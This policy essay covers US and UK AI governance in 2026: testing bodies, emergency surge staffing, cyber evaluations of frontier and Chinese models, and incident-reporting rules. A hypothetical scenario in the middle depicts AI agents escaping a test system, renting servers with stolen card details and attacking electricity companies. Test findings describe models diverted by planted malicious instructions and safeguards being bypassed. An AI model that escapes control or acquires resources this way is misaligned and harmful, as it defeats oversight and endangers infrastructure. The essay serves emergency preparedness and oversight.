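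Engineers from the private sector serve two-year tours in the US Tech Force, a federal programme. Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, reports plans for tracks within particular departments. Clearance for the NSA and other intelligence agencies can take a year or more, and a recruit who waits a year loses half the tour. Some of the work at the Energy Department, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's testing centre needs no clearance, so short-term staff can be useful there much sooner.

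Training helps people who already have authority. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the director of national intelligence and the Secretary of War 120 days to develop and implement an AI curriculum for national security staff. The curriculum must teach staff to use AI systems properly and keep up with what the most advanced ones can and cannot do. Practical instruction in using the tools may crowd out the harder subject of judging what they might do. One way to check is to give officials an old test report before and after the course and ask what they would decide.

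### The American testing centre in 2026

The US testing centre had no settled leadership for most of 2026. In April the administration hired a director for the centre, then called CAISI, and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. CNA reported this in October, citing the news site The Information.

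Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and been a vice president at the research organization MITRE, became director later in April. He resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express. One official cited in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) said the department had always understood the appointment as temporary. If so, the resignation itself matters less, but the administration had no lasting director while it was deciding how to test the most advanced models. Arvind Raman then became acting director. He also runs NIST, the centre's parent agency, and was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. The centre still had no permanent head on 8 November.

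During the year the Commerce centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The June directives had already given it little to do. The executive order lets NIST advise on a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the memorandum gives the Commerce Department no task. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in late November that the NSA runs the voluntary testing under the order. OpenAI supports federal testing and has suggested that the Commerce centre could host it.

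On 4 October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Trump also named Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report is therefore due in early February 2027.

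Eight days later, news emerged that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Late that month, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized recommendations from a White House AI task force, presumably the same group. The task force wanted regulators to give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report security weaknesses and incidents in good faith.

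### More influence or less independence

Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please AI companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, told the Associated Press that decisions with such large public consequences need a public explanation. Others think testers who work close to the president will have more influence and perhaps a bigger budget. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

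Both could be right, because a tester in the White House may speak to the president's advisers every day and still be unable to tell the public that a popular model failed. The centre was never as independent as a court, since it answered to the Commerce Secretary, who also works for the president. But it had some distance from the politicians who decide AI policy, and it published reports that outsiders could compare with the companies' own claims.

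The October plan did not cause the silence, since the reports had stopped by August. White House influence is harder to rule out altogether, because Kratsios and Cairncross had been invited to help run the centre months earlier. The loss of two directors might also explain much of the silence, since a small office without a permanent head may avoid publishing anything contentious.

The case for greater influence is also incomplete, because neither Kratsios nor Cairncross was among the Super Intelligence Force members Trump named, so test results may still have to pass from one White House group to another. Kupor, the Force's vice chair, said it was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Much of that work is already CAISSI's job. The move will look like a promotion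 if the Force recommends such checks and sends CAISSI the money and staff to run them, but the critics will have the better case if the reports stay secret and the companies choose outside auditors to do the checking.

### Why outside experts would arrive late

Most people with the technical knowledge to deal with an AI emergency work outside government. Surge capacity is the ability to bring them in within days. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that the United States lacks it. The report covers seven possible crises, from a theft of model weights to a military system that misinterprets its inputs, and sorts the necessary expertise into eight groups.

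It finds three hiring routes promising, each with a serious limit.

| Route | What it offers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | An agency can borrow someone and share the cost with the employer | Companies that operate for profit, including AI companies, cannot take part |
| Expert or consultant appointment | An agency can hire people from private companies | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
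| Schedule A, which exempts some jobs from competitive hiring | The expert can do a wider range of work | There is no way to share the cost, so the expert may take a large pay cut |

Even these routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, roughly in parallel with hiring, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes six months to over a year. Only US citizens can get either, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts in the country. Past drug use may also disqualify or discourage some candidates.

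Few engineers will sell their stock options for three weeks of public service, especially if restrictions on their later work last long after they leave. Their employers may also refuse to release them, because an AI company will most need its best security staff during the same crisis.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy based its findings on interviews and an analysis of the rules, not on records of a real AI emergency. Bringing people in normally takes three to six months. A determined president could probably bring in a handful faster, but it would be much harder to do so for dozens of people across several agencies competing for the same candidates.

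### A reserve of cleared experts

The report's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts from companies, universities and nonprofits in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods as "special government employees", a legal status for temporary staff. Their pay and job protection would be similar to those of military reservists. The report suggests that the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST could host the corps.

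Its five other recommendations are more modest:

- agencies should list the AI security experts they already employ, with their skills and clearances
- contracts should let agencies call on outside specialists at once, including "zero-hour" arrangements that keep experts on retainer
- Congress or OPM should create a hiring route for AI emergencies, or Congress should let companies lend staff under the existing Act
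- agencies should speed up clearances and treat past drug use consistently
- hiring managers should get enough technical help to recognize a good candidate.

The institute thinks that none of these would be enough alone, except possibly the reserve.

A reserve costs far less than permanent staff. If 200 members train for 15 days a year at $1,500 a day, the reserve costs $4.5 million a year before vetting and administration. Employing 200 permanent specialists at the $300,000 each assumed earlier would cost $60 million a year. But if the 200 members are spread evenly over the eight groups of expertise, each group has only 25 people. If half of them are available in a given week and a fifth of those have a conflict of interest, ten can come from each group. A reserve of 60 would supply three per group.

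Trump adopted part of the idea in NSPM-11. He gave OPM 120 days, until early October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. OPM could meet that deadline without having any experts ready to call. The law firm Crowell notes that the memorandum does not explain how OPM will create the reserve, which raises questions about the terms on which the government will use companies' staff and confidential knowledge. A company is unlikely to lend an engineer who might have to disclose how its unreleased model works.

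### One incident under both systems

A hypothetical incident shows where delays can arise. On a Monday, a cloud company finds AI agents running on servers rented with stolen card details. The agents have escaped from a software firm's test system and are trying passwords on the systems of two electricity companies. Intelligence agencies have secret evidence that a foreign state may be helping them. The government wants to call in six outside experts, but only one has a security clearance.

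| Day | Present system | With a working reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officials ring the experts they know. The company that built the model offers advice by phone. | A duty officer searches the list by skill, clearance and employer, and calls 12 people. |
| 2 | Two agencies ask for the same network specialist. Lawyers work out which hiring route fits each person. | Eight can come. Ethics officials rule out two who own shares in the model's developer. |
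| 3 | The developer's engineers suggest a fix, but they cannot see the intelligence. | Six reservists start work and read the intelligence that evening. |
| 7 | A defence contractor supplies the one cleared specialist. | The team finds how the agents obtain new servers, and cloud companies begin closing the accounts. |
| 14 | The developer blames the software firm, and the government has few people who can check. | Two employers want their staff back, so the duty officer calls replacements. |
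| 120 | The first ordinary appointment comes through. | The reservists' report on the incident is already in use for training. |
| 240 | The first new Top Secret clearance arrives. | |

If the agents start with 40 copies and that number doubles every three days, there will be about 80 copies when the reservists begin work and about 1,000 by day 14.

In this example, the present system does better than the hiring rules alone would suggest, because the government gets some help within a week through telephone calls and existing contracts. Its main weakness is that much of the help comes from the developer, which has a reputation and legal position to protect. The reserve's quick result on day 7 depends on the right people being on the list, and the six who arrive still need permanent officials to brief them, give them access to systems and decide whether to follow their advice.

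A government whose legislature will not approve a reserve could still set up much of what the second column describes, using contracts, a shared list of names, and clearances for perhaps 20 people. It should test the arrangement with an unannounced exercise and measure how long it takes for the first outside expert to read a real log file.

### The UK's unit for rogue agents

The UK is creating a permanent team for this kind of emergency. The October 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to "investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents", Professional Security reports. If the money were spread over four years and half went on equipment and other costs, it would pay for about 25 specialists at a time, at the £200,000 a year each assumed earlier. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes five or six people, so a unit of that size could run four or five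 desks.

Investigating an incident can conflict with responding to it. A responder wants to switch off an infected server at once, but an investigator may need it left running for an hour, because evidence of what an agent was doing can disappear from memory when the power goes off. The unit should settle before its first case who decides when the two conflict.

It will also need clear boundaries with other public bodies. AISI knows the models, the National Cyber Security Centre knows the networks, and police may want evidence for a prosecution. An emergency plan for loss of control should name the body that leads in the first hour and the events that start the response. It should list contacts at each AI and cloud company who will answer at night, and specify who can order a shutdown and under which legal power. Staff need a way to communicate if government systems fail, which is a real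 possibility given how many British services went offline in October. Someone must also decide when the emergency is over, so that temporary powers and teams end.

American policy shows how easily this job can go unassigned. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from losses of performance or data in AI systems. That definition suits a government tool that breaks or leaks secrets, but is a poor fit for agents that work properly and do something nobody authorized. The published text does not use the term again, so it gives no agency the task, although Trump also ordered a classified annex that may do so.

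Any emergency plan depends on the government hearing about the incident early. The White House task force recommended leniency for companies that report voluntarily and in good faith. This could help, because a company that fears a fine may consult its lawyers before it tells the government. But leniency could also protect a company whose carelessness let the attackers in. A narrower rule would protect the act of reporting and the information in the report, while still letting regulators punish negligence they can prove in other ways.

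### Judging appointees when experts disagree

Karnofsky wanted governments to hire people who weigh caution against competition. It is hard to assess whether a candidate does this well, because specialists in AI risk disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. An appointee who puts the chance at 2% may be as well informed as one who puts it at 50%. A government that appoints only people who share one estimate will not notice if that estimate is wrong.

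Professional background helps a little in judging an appointee. Trump's first AI advisers in his second term, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, came from technology investing. Clayton was a federal prosecutor and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Fortune (2026). None of these careers involves testing AI models. That would be a serious weakness in the head of a testing body, but it matters less in a coordinator who has good testers to consult and listens to them. Fall had a strong record in managing science, but he stayed for only three months and so gave the centre little stability. It is as important to consider how long an appointee is likely to stay, and who can remove them, as it is to consider their CV.

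An official's reasoning is a better basis for choosing him than his conclusions. Clayton and Kupor both oppose slowing AI development because other countries would carry on. Their argument is serious and rests on checkable facts, such as how close those countries are and whether they would accept limits themselves. A legislator could ask each of them what evidence would change his mind. An official who can name some is a better choice than one who can't, whichever side he is on.

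As director of national intelligence, Clayton is responsible under NSPM-11 for collecting and analyzing information about foreign AI. His role in the Super Intelligence Force also makes him responsible for coordinating policy that depends on that information. Holding both jobs should get him the facts quickly. But he has already taken a public position on a pause, so officials outside the Force should also review the intelligence and be free to disagree with his reading of it.

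Forecasts are a rougher but more objective test. Appointees can write down the chance of events that will be settled within a year, such as whether any model will pass a particular hacking test by June. A standard score is the square of the error, so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If a model passes, someone who said 80% scores 0.2² = 0.04 and someone who said 30% scores 0.7² = 0.49. Someone could do well on a single question by luck, so the comparison needs at least 20 or so. Even then, forecasting next year's test results well is weak evidence of good judgement about a catastrophe that has never happened.

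For that reason, a government should avoid relying on one adviser's estimate. It can put people with different views in the same office and have them write down which facts they dispute and what each would recommend before a major decision. An emergency may not leave time for this, so they should do as much as they can in advance, while planning for the incidents they expect.

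## Finding out what AI systems can do, at home and abroad

Officials need good information to weigh AI risk sensibly, and the companies that build advanced models hold most of it. A government can learn more in seven ways, but none of them covers everything.

| Channel | What it reveals | What it costs companies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluations | What a model can do under test conditions | Early access, staff time, perhaps a later release | Abilities nobody tests for, and models nobody hands over |
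| Confidential reports | Internal test results and security measures | Some staff time and the risk of a leak | Anything the company has not looked for |
| Published documents | Safety policies that outsiders can compare | Little, if the law spares trade secrets | Sensitive details, and whether the company keeps its promises |
| Audits | Whether a policy is good enough and the company follows it | More staff time, and outsiders see its secrets | Dangers that neither the policy nor the auditor considers |
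| Incident reports | What goes wrong in real use | Embarrassment and legal risk | Incidents that nobody detects |
| Protected whistleblowers | Dangers that managers hide or ignore | Very little, apart from some unfounded lawsuits | Dangers that employees do not notice or dare not report |
| Foreign intelligence | What developers abroad have built and plan to build | Nothing directly | Well-hidden work, and often the purpose of it |

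### What the British tests found

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested its hacking ability in two ways. One was a set of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

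These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that Mythos could attack a small, weakly defended network once somebody had given it access. They don't show whether it could attack a well-defended one. But the test understated the danger in one respect, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos was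 still improving when it reached the limit.

By May AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which took over the network in six of ten attempts, up from three. In three of ten attempts, it also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulation centred on industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to finish (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026)). The rise in network takeovers is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes real improvement more likely. A government that tests a model only when it first comes out can miss such changes, so its agreements with companies should also cover updates.

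AISI also estimates how fast these abilities are growing. It labels each task in a separate set with the time a human expert would need, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and another new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

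The evidence for rapid growth is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, so the set is too easy to show the limit of its ability. But leaving out any one of the earlier models changes the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's tests of software engineering imply a similar rate.

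AI agents are harder to test than models that answer questions. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, and testers will find it only if they read the whole record of its actions.

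### What officials did with the results

British ministers acted on the Mythos tests within days. On 15 April, in the open letter *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) cited AISI's findings and asked business leaders to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain the government's basic security certificate, and sign up for free warnings of attacks. About a week later the communications regulator, Ofcom, cited the same tests in a letter to operators of essential services. The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). They told financial firms to find and fix weaknesses faster and to check their suppliers, but did not mention AISI.

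The findings changed as they passed from one office to another. The two ministers wrote that the capabilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months. AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months, and only for the length of hacking tasks. Over a year, the ministers' rate gives an eightfold increase and AISI's gives slightly less than sixfold. The ministers also called Mythos "substantially" more capable than earlier models, while Ofcom wrote "incrementally". A company that received both letters could not tell how worried to be. AISI could prevent much of this confusion by giving every department the same short summary, with the figure, what it measures and its main limitation.

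None of the three documents imposed a new duty. The ministers admitted that their advice was the same as for ordinary cyberattacks, which fits AISI's finding that Mythos had beaten a weakly defended network. The Record reported that some experts, including the security specialist Bruce Schneier, thought early claims about Mythos might overstate the immediate threat. Basic security is worth having even if they are right. The letters helped only if companies followed the advice, which the government could check by comparing the number of new security certificates before and after 15 April.

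### Secret tests and public results

The United States moved in the opposite direction. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. He accepted that the NSA should help test them, but argued that published results help outside researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

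President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave three agencies 60 days to set up a secret process for testing AI models' hacking ability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model (Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026)). In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to work with Congress on a law that would publicly set out the evaluation process, so that companies and their customers would know the rules.

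There is good reason to keep test questions secret, because once a test circulates widely, companies may train models on it, and a high score then means little. The results can usually still be public. DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built with the American centre, has 600 questions that are new to the models. Scale nevertheless gave reporters the results for about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best managed about 67%. Even when a model recognized that a question might help someone make something dangerous, it usually answered. Publishing that finding informs the public and gives an attacker little help. However, a testing body has good reason to withhold details of an unrepaired weakness in a model's safeguards until the company has fixed it.

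### Reports, published policies and audits

Tests show what a model did, but a government also needs to know how its developer handles danger. Four laws or proposals and one code show the main ways to find out. The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act.

| Rule | What companies have to do | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
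| Abandoned US reporting rule | Report internal safety tests and the protection of model weights | The Commerce Department |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and report the most serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them | The public; a state office for incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a similar document, and report incidents within 72 hours | The public; a state office for incidents |
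| Illinois's audit law | Undergo audits | Auditors |
| EU code of practice | Write a safety framework and a report on each model, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European AI Office, which sees some documents but not all |

A published policy lets academics, journalists and rival companies look for gaps, which saves the government work. But companies leave out anything that might help a competitor or a hacker. Winter and Bullock therefore want rules requiring companies to publish their policies and to report the sensitive details to the government in confidence. They think states should leave confidential reporting to the federal government, because few states can store such information safely or make much use of it. Since the federal rule was dropped, the United States has had rules for publication but has lacked most of the confidential reporting.

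AI companies did little to stop the federal rule. None of the companies it covered objected to the basic idea during the official consultation, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often. The main objection came from conservatives who disliked the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. A reporting law passed by Congress would remove that objection.

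If companies must report only the results of the tests they run, a careful company that tests widely will report more problems than a careless one that tests very little, and officials comparing the reports could easily blame the wrong company. Better law cannot fully remove this weakness, but a reporting rule should include a minimum list of tests and require companies to say which ones they skipped.

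Auditors can also check whether a company's policy is good enough and whether its staff follow it, so Illinois's approach adds something to California's. Winter and Bullock expect the burden to be small if auditors keep secrets safe, and note that some leading companies have asked for audits. But the Associated Press points out that AI companies can restrict what the evaluation firms they invite may see, or stop using them. An auditor who needs the client's approval to see a document, or to be hired again next year, is likely to be lenient. A public body could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and deciding what access is necessary, while the company pays.

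Rules that require publication also face a legal threat. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has challenged a California law in court, using arguments that could endanger every AI transparency law, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

### The Medicare delay

An incident of unauthorized access involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how much the details of a reporting duty matter. The access happened on 18 June 2026. The company involved learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

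Most reporting deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident. The table shows the effect two such deadlines would have had, depending on when in August the company found out.

| Deadline | If the company found out on 1 August | If it found out on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | Government told after 40 days | Government told after 10 days |
| 15 days, as in California | 16 August, 25 days sooner | 15 September, no improvement |
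| 72 hours, as in New York | 4 August, 37 days sooner | 3 September, 7 days sooner |

A 72-hour rule would have helped in either case, but a 15-day rule might have made no difference. Between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before the company knew anything was wrong, and no deadline that starts with discovery can shorten that delay. A duty to keep records of what AI systems do and to check those records every week for signs of intrusion might have shortened it. If the first weekly check had caught the access by 25 June, a 72-hour rule would have required the company to tell the government by 28 June. This assumes the company's records contained enough to reveal the problem.

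None of the laws in the earlier table would have ensured that the report reached Australia. Under the American laws, incident reports go to state offices, and under the EU code they go to the European AI Office. California's definition of an incident is also narrow. For example, it covers loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured, so access to health insurance records would probably not have counted.

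The most useful rule for a case like this would require companies to tell the owner of the affected system within 72 hours, wherever the owner is, and to send fuller details later. Australia could impose it on any company that does business there. Companies would sometimes raise false alarms, and early reports would contain mistakes, but an early warning would let the owner of a health system start changing passwords while the facts are still unclear.

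### Protecting employees who report danger

An employee may know about a danger that managers have decided not to test for or report. Most people at the leading AI companies work under California law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53 adds protection for reports of catastrophic risks, but only for staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks. An engineer on another team who reports such a risk may have no protection if the company isn't breaking the law.

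Winter and Bullock think this gap is serious because releasing a dangerous model may be legal. In their example, if a company had released a model with the same hacking ability as Mythos to the public without warning, it would probably have broken no law, yet the harm could have been considerable.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close the gap in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan bill in 2025. It would ban retaliation against anyone who tells the appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock were still urging Congress to pass it. Like the bill to fund the American testing centre, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report AI Act violations, but it generally does not protect an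 employee who reports a danger that breaks no EU law.

Legal protection for employees who report dangers costs little, but a report is not much use if the official who receives it cannot tell a real danger from a workplace dispute. The law should name a recipient that has technical staff and a secure way to receive reports. Some employees will still stay silent, because winning an unfair dismissal case two years later does not restore a career in an industry with only a few large employers.

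### Testing Chinese models

Much of what a government wants to know about foreign AI is public. Chinese companies often release open-weight models, which anyone can download, so American and British officials can test them without the developer's permission. CAISI published at least four such evaluations between September 2025 and July 2026, the last with AISI.

| Published | Models | What testers measured | Main findings |
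|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three from DeepSeek | Performance, cost, security, political bias and popularity, with 19 benchmarks | Behind American models, and much easier to misuse |
| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Performance, censorship in four languages, and downloads | Best Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Performance in five fields, and cost | About eight months behind the best American models |
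| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Hacking ability and safeguards | Well behind the best American models at hacking, with weak safeguards |

The first evaluation covered more than ability. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In December, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the bias.

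The figure of eight months comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI (2026) fitted these numbers to the results and converted them to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months before it.

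In DeepSeek's own tests, its model performed about as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that the model could not have seen in training. But that figure is an average, and the results differed widely between fields. DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97% against 100% on one test, but did far worse on a hacking test, scoring an estimated 32% against 71%.

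The government that runs these evaluations has an interest in the results. Announcing the first one, the Commerce Secretary said it showed "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests there may be a political agenda and objects that CAISI shows the gap widening, while an independent index shows it roughly constant. CAISI and the index use different tests, so both could be right. CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American companies. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but by May 2026 it found DeepSeek's new model cheaper on five of seven tests.

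Other estimates of the gap are smaller. In July AISI found one open-weight model 4 to 7 months behind the best models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in August that China might be only 3 to 6 months behind. These figures cover different skills and models, so an official who quotes one should say which gap it measures.

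The July test of Kimi K3 shows that governments can evaluate a model quickly enough to warn companies before anyone can download it. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. On "The Last Ones", a test of attacking a network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. In 41 tests on a web browser's code, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

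CAISI published this evaluation six weeks after it was reportedly ordered to stop, so it had not gone completely silent. But Khanna complained that it no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though Trump's own AI Action Plan had called for them. If the government publishes only the hacking results, businesses have to check for propaganda and censorship themselves.

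Public tests also have limits that more staff will not remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations fail to detect, and that much of their use in the American economy is hard to track. Testing a released model gives only a minimum estimate of what its developer can do, since the company may have a better, unreleased one.

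### Learning what foreign developers keep secret

Karnofsky's first practical suggestion, gathering intelligence on foreign AI, is meant to prevent both surprise and needless racing. An intelligence service needs to learn how many advanced chips foreign developers have, how large their current training runs are, what their unreleased models can do, and how well they protect those models. Protection matters because a third country or a criminal group may soon steal a badly guarded model. Analysts can estimate a data centre's power supply from satellite photographs, but they cannot tell from the photographs whether it is training a new model or running an old one for customers.

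A country's intentions for AI are harder to learn than its capabilities. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) notes that people in Washington sometimes describe AI policy as a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, while discussion in Beijing focuses on practical uses in industry. Beijing wanted AI to be a $100 billion industry and to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries, such as healthcare and manufacturing, by 2030. An American analyst who assumes that China shares Washington's goal may mistakenly see computers meant for factory robots as part of a race to superintelligence. RAND was describing China in mid-2025, and Chinese leaders' aims may have changed since, which is one reason to keep collecting intelligence.

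How a rival makes progress also matters. The House committee believes that much of China's apparent progress comes from extracting the abilities of American models. If so, a faster American effort would also speed up China, its closest follower, and the American lead would grow less than supporters of that effort expect. The claim comes from politicians who want action against China, so intelligence analysts with no policy to defend would be well placed to check it.

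### What the missile gap teaches

The best-known case of intelligence correcting an overestimate is the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many American officials and politicians believed that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. American analysts had little direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had, so they estimated how many missiles its factories could build.

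Better evidence came in August 1960, when the United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite. Over the following year, analysts could search much of the Soviet Union for launch sites. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. By September it had fallen to between 10 and 25, and the gap turned out to favour the United States.

This supports Karnofsky's argument that knowing a rival is behind is as valuable as knowing it is ahead. It also shows that the kind of evidence matters more than the amount. After years of argument about Soviet factories had settled little, photographs of launch sites settled the main question in about a year. AI has no equivalent of a launch site. Analysts can count chips and data centres, but a model is a file, and two companies with the same number of chips can produce models of very different ability. Intelligence on AI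 will therefore probably leave more room for disagreement than the satellite photographs did.

The correction also did less to slow the arms race than one might hope. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after it knew it was ahead. The atomic bomb is a still more worrying example. Fear of a German bomb had helped to start the Manhattan Project, and in late 1944 an Allied mission found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. By then the project had momentum and other purposes, and it continued. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left as a result of the finding.

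### How intelligence can feed a race

An official who already believes in racing can read almost any finding as support, taking a three-month Chinese lag as a reason to hurry to stay ahead and an eight-month lag as evidence that hurrying has worked and should continue. After Kimi K3's release, the debate turned immediately to restrictions. Within weeks, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) set out an American policy for Chinese models, and in November the House committee compared those models to the Huawei telecoms equipment that the United States spent billions of dollars removing. Some restrictions may be justified, but neither response addresses whether a lead of several months gives American companies time to be more careful.

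Ambiguous reports make the problem worse. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a rival is close to a dangerous system, and a satellite then photographs a large new data centre. They would expect to see one 90% of the time if the rival were close and 60% of the time if it were not, since data centres have many uses. The photograph should raise their estimate from 20% to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%, but a minister who sees only the photograph may treat it as proof that the rival is close.

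A government can guard against this by requiring analysts to estimate how likely the same evidence would be if the rival were not close. Before the intelligence arrives, ministers should also write down which findings would lead them to slow down. If they cannot name any, better intelligence on foreign AI will help them race more efficiently but will not prevent the unnecessary race Karnofsky feared.

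## Funding alignment research

Karnofsky wanted governments to fund alignment research, which is meant to make AI systems safer. Testing a model or gathering intelligence on a foreign developer can reveal a danger but doesn't make the system safer. AI companies and philanthropists already pay for a good deal of alignment research, so an official with a budget for it should first ask what the money would add.

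One argument for public funding of alignment research is that companies have reason to spend less on it than it is worth to society. A reliable way to keep advanced AI under control would help everyone, including the rivals of the company that discovered it, and that company could not charge them all. A company will usually pay to fix failures that its customers notice, such as invented facts. It has much less reason to pay for mathematics that may matter only for far more capable systems, or for experiments that might show its own approach cannot work.

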